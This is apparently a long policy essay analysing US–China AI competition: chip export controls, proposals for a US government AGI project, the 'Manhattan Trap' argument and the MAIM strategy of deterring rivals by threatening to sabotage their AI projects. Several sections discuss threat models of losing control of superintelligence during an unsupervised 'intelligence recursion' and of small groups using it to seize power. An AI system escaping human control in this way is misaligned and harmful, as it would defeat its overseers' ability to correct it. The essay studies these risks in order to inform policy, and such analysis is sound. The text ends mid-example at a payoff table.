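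Beijing's delay of the H200 sales suggests that this policy no longer depends on American restrictions. China's government may have learned from the controls that American supply is unreliable. If so, the controls are still partly to blame, but loosening them did not undo the effect.

The controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips China can make and how good those chips are. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. By Epoch AI's estimates, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, measured in computing power. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that the company's output would fall from 5% of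 Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

China has almost certainly lost more compute to the export controls so far than it has gained from them. Huawei's 2026 output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If China could freely buy a tenth of Nvidia's output, it would get 2.3 million, more than twice Huawei's total, and Huawei would have made some of its chips even without the controls. The balance after 2030 is much less certain. Huawei plans to make up for its less advanced factories by stacking layers of circuits. If that works, an industry that grew up under the controls could supply China with chips that no foreign government can cut off.

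### More efficient training

Scarcity can also push developers to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers used part of each chip to manage traffic between machines and wrote special code to work around the chips' slow connections, which resulted directly from the October 2022 rules.

Working around the chip controls was only a small part of what made DeepSeek efficient. The company also used designs that activate only a fraction of a model at a time, which American developers had worked on for years, and every AI company has a reason to cut its costs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that access to chips is his company's biggest barrier, which suggests that scarcity is not good for it. In a hypothetical case where the controls cut a developer's chips to a quarter of what it would have bought and made it a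 third more efficient, it would still have only a third of the effective compute it would have had without them.

More efficient methods may do more harm by spreading to all developers than by helping China catch up. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too, and everyone may have reached dangerous capabilities slightly sooner. Chatham House argues that better algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and that smaller models are becoming more valuable for particular uses. If so, any given shortage of chips will cause less delay over time, with or without the controls.

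### Retaliation through critical minerals

China's restrictions on minerals are its clearest direct response to chip export controls. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands announced limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China said that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would need licences. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted HBM, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and ten days later China greatly expanded its controls on rare earths. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a professor at a Beijing university, attributed that escalation to the American decision.

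The timing leaves little doubt that American controls set off these measures, but China already had the means to restrict mineral exports and had used them in 2010, when it cut rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute. In April 2025 it restricted several rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs, which had nothing to do with AI. Without chip controls, China would probably still have used mineral exports to put pressure on other countries, but less often.

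The effect of this retaliation on AI risk is less clear, since a gallium shortage doesn't make Chinese developers skip safety tests. It does give Beijing a way to weaken the controls, and after Trump and Xi Jinping met in October 2025, both governments suspended the measures they had introduced that autumn. Rhodium Group warns that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, which could lead to war. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States, which counts against this forecast.

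In July 2026, when the three chip measures were heading for the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### Lost leverage

The United States can threaten to cut off China's chip supply only while it still sells China chips. Each new restriction leaves less to withhold and gives China another reason to do without American chips. Trump's officials gave this as a reason for selling the H200 to China, but Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy it suggests that China was unwilling to stay dependent.

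The United States can still offer to lift the controls, and that offer becomes more valuable to China as Chinese chips fall further behind. However, Washington has already eased controls in exchange for rare earths and a share of Nvidia's revenue, so Chinese officials may see the controls as something to bargain over in a trade dispute. Some critics add that the United States normally reserves such severe measures for pariah states. They argue that a country that faces these measures without having behaved like a pariah has less to lose by starting to.

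These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how the controls affect US leverage over China. The best evidence would be a Chinese concession on AI safety, or a refusal to make one, that officials could trace to the controls, but neither is on record.

### Are export controls AI safety?

The fifth worry is that the controls make people in China less willing to discuss safety. Zilan Qian, who writes about AI in China, raises it in an essay arguing that people should not call export controls "AI safety". According to Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by someone who works on the controls, Qian describes American researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, or assumed that Chinese nationals would support it. She argues that confusing export controls with AI safety offends the people whose help Americans need on other safety problems.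 She quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

Silicon Ranch accepts that this happens but attributes it to a gap in the researchers' reasoning. They think everyone wants to avoid extinction and the risk grows as powerful AI spreads, so everyone should support limits on its spread. They overlook who would still have powerful AI under those limits. Controls create winners and losers, so a Chinese researcher can share the fear of extinction and still reject them. The essay concludes that the controls reduce the risk, but that supporters should present them as political and not expect help from the people the controls target.

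The essay then ranks controls combined with engagement as the best policy, controls alone as second, and engagement alone as last. It argues that the combination is feasible because different organisations do each part. RAND works on controls, while groups such as METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. It also points out that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

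The essay supports its ranking by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, where preventing their spread while cooperating on reactor safety is better than doing either alone. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most countries without nuclear weapons signed a treaty giving them up, in return for access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. China has made no such agreement on AI, and it is already the second AI power. The essay also argues that "AI safety" should include preventing surveillance and human rights abuses. Many people would welcome that, but this broader definition strengthens Qian's point because it includes opposition to China's government.

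Silicon Ranch concedes that limiting China's frontier models is probably not yet necessary for safety. It suggests that the United States refuse to sell chips but give Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous uses. This would keep the chips under US physical control without holding back ordinary development. The November 2026 rule does nearly the reverse, since it allows access to more than about 750 H100s only where the data centre's supplier has a licence. Chinese developers may respond by moving their training to China, where American companies could not monitor it.

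There is little evidence on how much the controls have reduced cooperation. China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, two weeks after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and Silicon Ranch reports some success in discussing safety frameworks since then. Cooperation is possible under the controls, but there might have been more without them. In The East is Read's *Xiao Qian*, a scholar at Tsinghua University makes a typical Chinese objection, that technology barriers in the name of security could stifle AI development around the world. Qian's anecdotes show resentment among researchers, whose views may differ from those of the officials who decide whether to negotiate.

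### Controls and a later agreement

Many safety advocates support the controls because they might help enforce an agreement to limit AI. Governments would need to know where the large clusters of chips are, which is easier when a few companies make nearly all the chips and track them. The Chip Security Act would start to build a tracking system. Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for American audits. Controls could also give China a reason to sign an agreement, if the United States offered chips in return for inspections.

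The objection is that the controls make the agreement harder to reach and verify. China is unlikely to accept American tracking as neutral. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained ways to track it or shut it down, which Nvidia denied. The controls also encourage smuggling, and nobody registers smuggled chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled compute differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. Inspectors would first have to find those chips, and China's government would have to admit that they were there. Huawei's growth causes a similar problem, because no foreign company knows how many chips Huawei makes or where they go.

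The two governments have never negotiated limits on AI training, so neither side can settle this by citing past talks. But the tracking system doesn't depend on the ban on sales. The United States could require tracking on every chip it exports and sell more of them, which would leave fewer chips uncounted. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* proposes a broader approach of this sort, combining a narrower list of restricted goods with cooperation on standards and AI governance. An advocate who mainly wants a verifiable agreement has reason to prefer something like this to the bills before Congress, two of which would restrict sales further.

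### How well the race effects are known

Most of the good measurements of chip export controls concern their direct benefit, which is limiting China's compute. Researchers can estimate, with wide margins of error, how much compute China has, how many chips are smuggled in and how many Huawei makes. Together, these estimates suggest that the controls have left China with substantially less compute than it would otherwise have.

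Among the race effects, only China's retaliation through mineral exports is well documented, and it is only loosely connected to AI safety. It is a sound inference that the controls steered Chinese customers towards Huawei and prompted some of DeepSeek's engineering, but how much they added to China's existing plans is not known. Claims about leverage, China's willingness to negotiate and a war over Taiwan are guesses, though some are well informed. The hope that the United States will use its lead for safety is also a guess. A funder of the chip project therefore has figures for how much the controls slow China down, but no measure of whether they make Chinese developers less careful.

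## Calls for a government AGI project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and a congressional commission each brought the idea of a government AGI project to US policymakers' attention. Such a project would speed up AI development in the United States, rather than slowing China down as chip controls are meant to do.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he cannot believe that it would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up. He expects the companies to work for the government much as defence contractors do, rather than be nationalised outright, and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site. He also argues for the project, saying that only a state can keep out Chinese spies and provide a proper chain of command for a weapon as powerful as superintelligence.

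In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give AI equipment a "DX rating", its highest priority, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

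Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and compared it to both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project. It might therefore look less like a secret state laboratory than its name suggests. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also want a national effort but think the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model. They prefer Apollo, which drew on the whole of society.

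### The evidence about China

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report does little to support this. A critic who went through its nearly 800 pages found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommends that the United States race to build it. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, describes large Chinese investments in AI for economic growth, military use and self-sufficiency. It also cites the atomic bomb China built through a national programme in 1964, which shows that China can run such a project but is not evidence of a current one. According to the same chapter, the United States leads in AI models and total compute.

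Kuiken had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to warn them. His own argument therefore did not depend on evidence of a Chinese project. Some caution of this kind is reasonable when a rival can hide its work. But no evidence about China could count against his argument, and an official in Beijing could use the same argument to justify a Chinese project.

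The commission's own staff later described a different Chinese strategy. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, finds that China is betting on cheap, open models that spread through the whole economy rather than on a single breakthrough. The Chinese term often translated as AGI means broadly capable AI, and official documents link it to goals such as manufacturing productivity. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it lacks chips.

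### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It was the closest the government came to the commission's idea in the year after the report. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's goal is faster scientific research, not AGI. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and use them to train scientific models and run AI agents that help with experiments. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These three companies continued to develop competing frontier models.

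The mission could make a later AGI project easier because it builds up shared computers and contracts. Chinese officials who see a president invoke the Manhattan Project to describe it may also suspect that its scientific goals are a cover. Other American policies suggest that the government is not in an all-out race. Although Trump had declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", Rendall and colleagues in October 2026 took Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the government had not consistently adopted a racing posture.

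### One project or several

The first safety argument for a single state project is that it could better protect models from theft. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. If China can copy the best American model, the United States keeps little of the lead that would give it time for safety work. A state project could vet its staff, isolate its computers and use the government's counter-intelligence services.

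A single project would also reduce the number of competitors. In the Armstrong model, six companies, three in each country, chose a safety level of 0.28 at an enmity of 0.6. If the three American companies merged, four teams would remain and safety would rise to

1/(4 × 0.6) = 0.42.

If China merged its companies too, safety would reach 0.83. But a state project might make the two countries more hostile to each other. If enmity rose to 0.9 and only the US had merged its companies, safety would fall back to 0.28.

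A single national project would also have more freedom to slow down, because its head would have to worry only about foreign competitors, while a company that pauses may lose customers to American ones. This freedom helps only if the people in charge want to slow down, and the commission proposed a programme whose stated purpose is racing. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were "risks along the way" to confront.

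In 2024, the research group Forethought examined whether there should be just one Western AGI project and found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Merging projects would end the race between Western companies but could intensify the one with China. A single project might have better security, but it would be a more tempting target for spies. Forethought tentatively opposed centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power in too few hands.

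Opponents of a state project also worry that a law funding a race to AGI would show Beijing the US government's intentions much more clearly than a new OpenAI model does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing can convince a rival that it must also race to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is impossible, even when restraint is possible. They also say that no race to AGI was under way in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models.

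A state AGI project would probably require its researchers to hold security clearances and keep its models secret. This secrecy would protect the American lead, but it would remove some of the evidence that could reassure China that the United States was not racing. Outside scientists and American voters would also find it harder to check whether the project was safe.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the beliefs that motivate a race and argue that the same beliefs make it self-defeating. Their argument goes as follows:

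1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene, and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. If they did not understand it, they would have no reason to race.
3. A rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres.
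4. Losing control would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's, and very rapid progress would leave little time to learn how to control it.
5. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. They could stage a coup, so a project meant to protect American democracy might end it.
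6. The contest is therefore a trust dilemma, and each government should hold back if it expects the other to.

A supporter of the project might reply to the third step that China would not attack if it were unaware of the project's importance, but then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. Keeping the project secret would also be difficult, because China could observe its energy use, construction and supply chains. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Better security against theft doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

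Rendall and colleagues doubt that war is so likely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and may be unwilling to fight a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. This objection weakens the second premise, so it also weakens the case for racing.

The last step depends on how bad racing is. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2, and holding back alone 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even quite unreliable inspections could support an agreement.

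Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It builds anyway, because it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. Restraint would be the better choice only if the United States were more than 90% confident that China would hold back too.

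The required confidence differs so much because racing alone is nearly as bad as a mutual race in the first set of payoffs, while in the second example the Americans succeed nine times out of ten. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but their conclusion holds only if the combined risk of war, loss of control and dictatorship is high, or if China is nearly certain to show restraint.

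Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Inspectors could then check it without learning many other military secrets. Their expectation is doubtful because companies train the most capable general-purpose models in commercial data centres and sell them to ordinary customers. It may be hard to distinguish a superintelligence project from work on a better product. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that training spread across many sites would make an agreement harder to enforce.

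### Is there a prize to win?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose a race, but question the first premise. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The rival could stay close by stealing the leader's models or training its own on their outputs. The leader might also lose control of its AI before using it to dominate anyone.

If they are right, there is less to gain from racing, but some of the dangers in the Manhattan Trap are also smaller. A rival that can keep up has less reason to attack, and more gradual progress leaves more time to learn to control AI. The two arguments therefore work better as alternatives than together, because racing is very dangerous if it could bring dominance and otherwise there is much less to gain from it. Neither argument rules out trying to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish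 from a race to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance is uncertain. Mutual restraint stays at 3 and holding back alone at 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning that it is no longer better whatever the rival does.

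This result is weaker than it sounds. If the rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and even slight doubt about the rival makes it the better choice. This problem comes from the order of the payoffs, which is the only thing about them that the paper asks readers to rely on.

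Their case therefore needs more support, and they point to the benefits of cooperation and the influence one country's restraint can have on the other. For example, if cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country should hold back whenever it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. Their payoffs also leave out the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. Including it would strengthen the case for restraint.

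Critics' best safety argument is that racing makes it harder to find and fix dangerous behaviour, whatever the payoffs of winning or losing. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition prevents developers from stopping when a system fails. A state project could avoid these problems only if it used its lead to develop AI more slowly than companies would have.

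### A rival with different beliefs

China might not share the beliefs that make racing look self-defeating. If its leaders have not yet recognised the importance of superintelligence, an American official may want to build it before they do. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States would then have no reason to race, but this is too quick, because China could start later. Still, a public Manhattan Project would be a poor way to exploit China's inattention, since it would probably alert China's leaders to the importance of superintelligence.

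The harder case is a government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance but does not worry about losing control of it. Such a government may want to race even if the other side holds back, so American restraint would not be enough to prevent a race. This resembles what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which only the leader pauses. The United States would then need to change China's beliefs or incentives, because it could not count on China to conclude on its own that racing is a trap.

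Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic because each country can influence the other's choice. This is a fair answer to the claim that China will inevitably race, but it does not show how much American restraint would influence China. The mismatch in beliefs could also be reversed, since a Chinese official who read Kuiken's answer about loss of control might conclude that Washington was the side that would race regardless of the danger.

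### Predicting a project

Some people predict an AGI race without wanting one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which they describe as "predicted, not endorsed". Aschenbrenner both predicted a race and endorsed one, so calling his essays a forecast does not rebut the charge that he encouraged it.

Predicting that the United States will race can lead China to race, just as advocating a race can, because China responds to what it expects the United States to do. Suppose that China would hold back if it thought the United States at least 50% likely to do the same, and that it currently puts the chance at 60%. If a well-connected American's forecast lowered that estimate to 40%, China would race, even if the forecaster hoped to prevent this. An essay in favour of a government project would have the same effect only if China thought the essay likely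 to influence the US government. A credible forecast could therefore do more harm than a call for a race from someone without political influence.

Forecasters can reduce this risk by explaining what would make the prediction fail. For example, saying that China will probably respond with its own project if Congress funds one gives Congress a reason not to, whereas saying only that Congress will fund one makes a race look inevitable. A scenario that ends in disaster may also make both governments more worried about losing control, although readers can remember the race and forget the ending.

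The harm also depends on whether the forecast is right. If the United States is going to start a project anyway, the forecast mainly gives China earlier notice. Otherwise, the forecast may lead China to respond to a project the United States was not going to start, and that response could then persuade Washington to start one.

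## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Katzke and Futerman oppose starting an American superintelligence project partly because China might attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a policy on the same danger in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt had chaired the national security commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, the Pentagon contractor. They argue that great powers can deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think AI powers are already in roughly this position, and they want governments to make it more stable.

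### Why a rival would attack

Like the Manhattan Trap, the argument starts with a country that is behind in the AI race. Waiting is dangerous for that country because the leader could use superintelligence to dominate it or could lose control of the system, which would endanger even the leader's allies. The leader's promises would not reassure it, just as Russia, in an example from Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful use.

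*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence mainly to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. The paper describes this as the most likely route to dominance, and as a plausible route to losing control because people would supervise very little of the work.

The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. A state would start with the mildest and go further only if its rival carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja think such threats are feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to hide easily. Most AI companies also have poor security.

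Several measures are meant to keep the ladder from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a bigger one. They would build data centres far from cities, so that attacks would kill fewer people. They would also let rivals inspect their projects, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals felt threatened. These measures would keep each side's AI work visible and vulnerable to the other. A Manhattan Project of the kind the congressional commission proposed would do the opposite. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose it because they expect rivals to notice it and respond.

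### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

MAIM is one part of a three-part strategy. The second part, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI and the chips it runs on away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who have no large data centres to threaten. The third, competitiveness, is about using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The three parts are compatible if deterrence rules out only the sprint to superintelligence, because rival states could then compete in everything short of that while both keeping AI weapons from terrorists.

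In practice the parts often conflict. Security that keeps a criminal gang from stealing a model also makes it harder for a rival state to see what the developer is doing. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists not pursuing level 5 security among the policies for people who favour MAIM. A state AGI project would need that level to keep Chinese spies out, so the security case for such a project conflicts directly with MAIM.

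Stealing a model might even count as a mild form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides. One of MAIM's defenders makes this point in a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). If that is right, better security takes away a frightened rival's mildest option and leaves it with the harsher ones.

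Chip controls cause a similar problem when they target China as well as rogue actors. Delaney points out that China may see no need for sabotage if it expects to follow closely behind the United States, but that a shortage of compute could keep it from competing even if it stole models. Controls would then make sabotage more attractive. A government could avoid this by aiming its controls only at terrorists, but would then give up the lead over China that most supporters of the controls want.

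### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the victim could still destroy the attacker. MAIM compares poorly with MAD on most of the conditions that deterrence theorists consider important.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rival see the forbidden act? | Yes, usually in time to respond | Data centres are visible, but new algorithms and the purpose of a training run may not be |
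| Is the red line clear? | Yes, a nuclear strike | No, AI research becomes automated gradually |
| Does the threatened response work? | Almost certainly | It may only delay the project |
| Is the threat credible? | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Doubtful, since the victim may have nuclear weapons |
| Does striking first pay? | No, if the victim can retaliate | Perhaps, if waiting means domination |

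Wildeford and Delaney conclude that MAIM fails four of seven such conditions and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD was only a teaching aid. They argue that under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Sabotage would therefore disable the project even if the saboteur's own forces could not survive a first strike or the victim could not tell who was responsible.

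This is a fair reply on attribution, but under MAIM a government also has to act before the harm occurs, based on a forecast of what a rival's project will become. Nuclear retaliation does not have this difficulty, because a government can wait until it sees missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is weak evidence about China and the United States. The early Cold War is a closer parallel. A reader of Delaney's review points out that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on Moscow. The United States never launched one, even though it had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to become a dangerous nuclear rival.

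### What each side can see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest argument that rivals' progress is hard to observe in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, many of them at several sites, and a sudden breakthrough at any of them could leave a rival too little time to understand it and respond. Each side can also spread false information about its progress.

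Spying is itself provocative, because the same operation can check on a rival's progress and steal its methods. Arnold thinks it also favours China, because American laboratories are relatively open and insecure, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that watches for foreign agents. Chinese companies publish more of their models, though, which partly offsets this advantage.

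Poor observation can lead a government to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack a harmless project. The second error could be common even if everyone acts sensibly. Suppose a government puts the harm from domination by a rival at 100 and the harm from a successful strike, including the likely retaliation, at 20. If the chance that the rival is about to succeed is q, the expected harm from waiting is 100q, so the government should strike once q is above 20%. Four out of five strikes at that threshold would hit a project that was not about to succeed. If worse retaliation raised the harm from a strike to 60, the government would wait until q was 60%, and there would be fewer false alarms. But anything that makes governments wait for stronger evidence before striking also weakens MAIM as a deterrent, because the threat of sabotage becomes less credible.

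RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned of premature attacks soon after the strategy came out. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to them and to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, similarly find that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in an open race. A race without MAIM is the right comparison, but this does not show that MAIM is safer. A government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects is more likely to act on a false alarm, because it has staked its reputation on the promise and will have prepared the means to carry it out.

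### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writing for himself, objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that systems that write ordinary software can also speed up AI research, and that the speed-up grows smoothly. A developer can move towards fully automated research in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows even less.

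Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as a rival's ordinary AI services, but that would be a form of blackmail that states have reason to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. If talks failed to make a red line clear, a small act of sabotage could.

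The power grid is a favourable example for Hendrycks and Khoja because everyone would notice if it failed, whereas the moment AI research became fully automated might go unnoticed. They also say that most frontier AI companies are planning for such a recursion. MAIM would therefore forbid something these companies already plan to do, and a government that wanted to respect the red line would have to regulate them first.

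Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute. Inspectors can count factories and data centres more easily than they can measure automation. An earlier line would delay many of the benefits of AI, and would be closer to a ban on advanced AI than to a truce between developers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier red lines, so their disagreement with Abecassis is partly about timing.

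### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Deterrence by denial makes a forbidden act likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to harm whoever commits it, even if it succeeds. MAIM mainly relies on denial. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can prevent enough AI development for this to work. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a damaged model, move work to another site or repair the hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

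If denial fails, a state could threaten punishment against targets unrelated to AI. According to MIRI's essay, this is usually less stable and more likely to escalate.

Rehman and his colleagues have a different objection. A government loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival successfully sabotages it, so it may as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and an attempt costs 5. If giving up the project yields nothing, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of success.

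Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping all AI development. If states threaten only the riskiest methods, a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. In the same example, suppose slower development that nobody sabotages is worth 40. The attempt is worth 100(1 − p) − 5, where p is the chance that sabotage succeeds, which is below 40 when p is above 55%. An acceptable alternative therefore makes a fairly unreliable threat much more effective. But the alternative is worth 40 only if the government trusts its rival to hold back too, since slower development is worth little to a country that expects to come second.

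The threat of sabotage also deters only if a government would dare to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Firing missiles at a data centre would also break today's norms, which treat training AI as a normal activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials learn what is at stake, and they compare the shift to the acceptance of MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

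Delaney tries to put a number on all this, for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Given that, he puts the chance at 60% that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and given both, at 60% that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war:

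0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

This calculation leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most hope for, in which the threat makes the United States hold back and China never has to attack. The chance that MAIM slows AI could therefore be higher than 25% even if all three of Delaney's estimates are right. The estimates are also very subjective. One reader puts the chances at 90%, 95% and 70%, which gives about 60%, but only for low-level sabotage such as hacking. Another doubts that ageing party leaders would be nearly confident enough in such an outlandish danger to risk a war over it.

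### Is there a stable equilibrium?

A forum essay, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, makes a more fundamental objection: MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, so it invites miscalculation. Taken literally, this can't be right for a game with a limited number of players and choices, because John Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium if the players can choose at random. But a small example shows what might be wrong. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair:

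| | Rival leaves it alone | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, −3 |
| **Leader sprints** | 3, −10 | −2, −3 |

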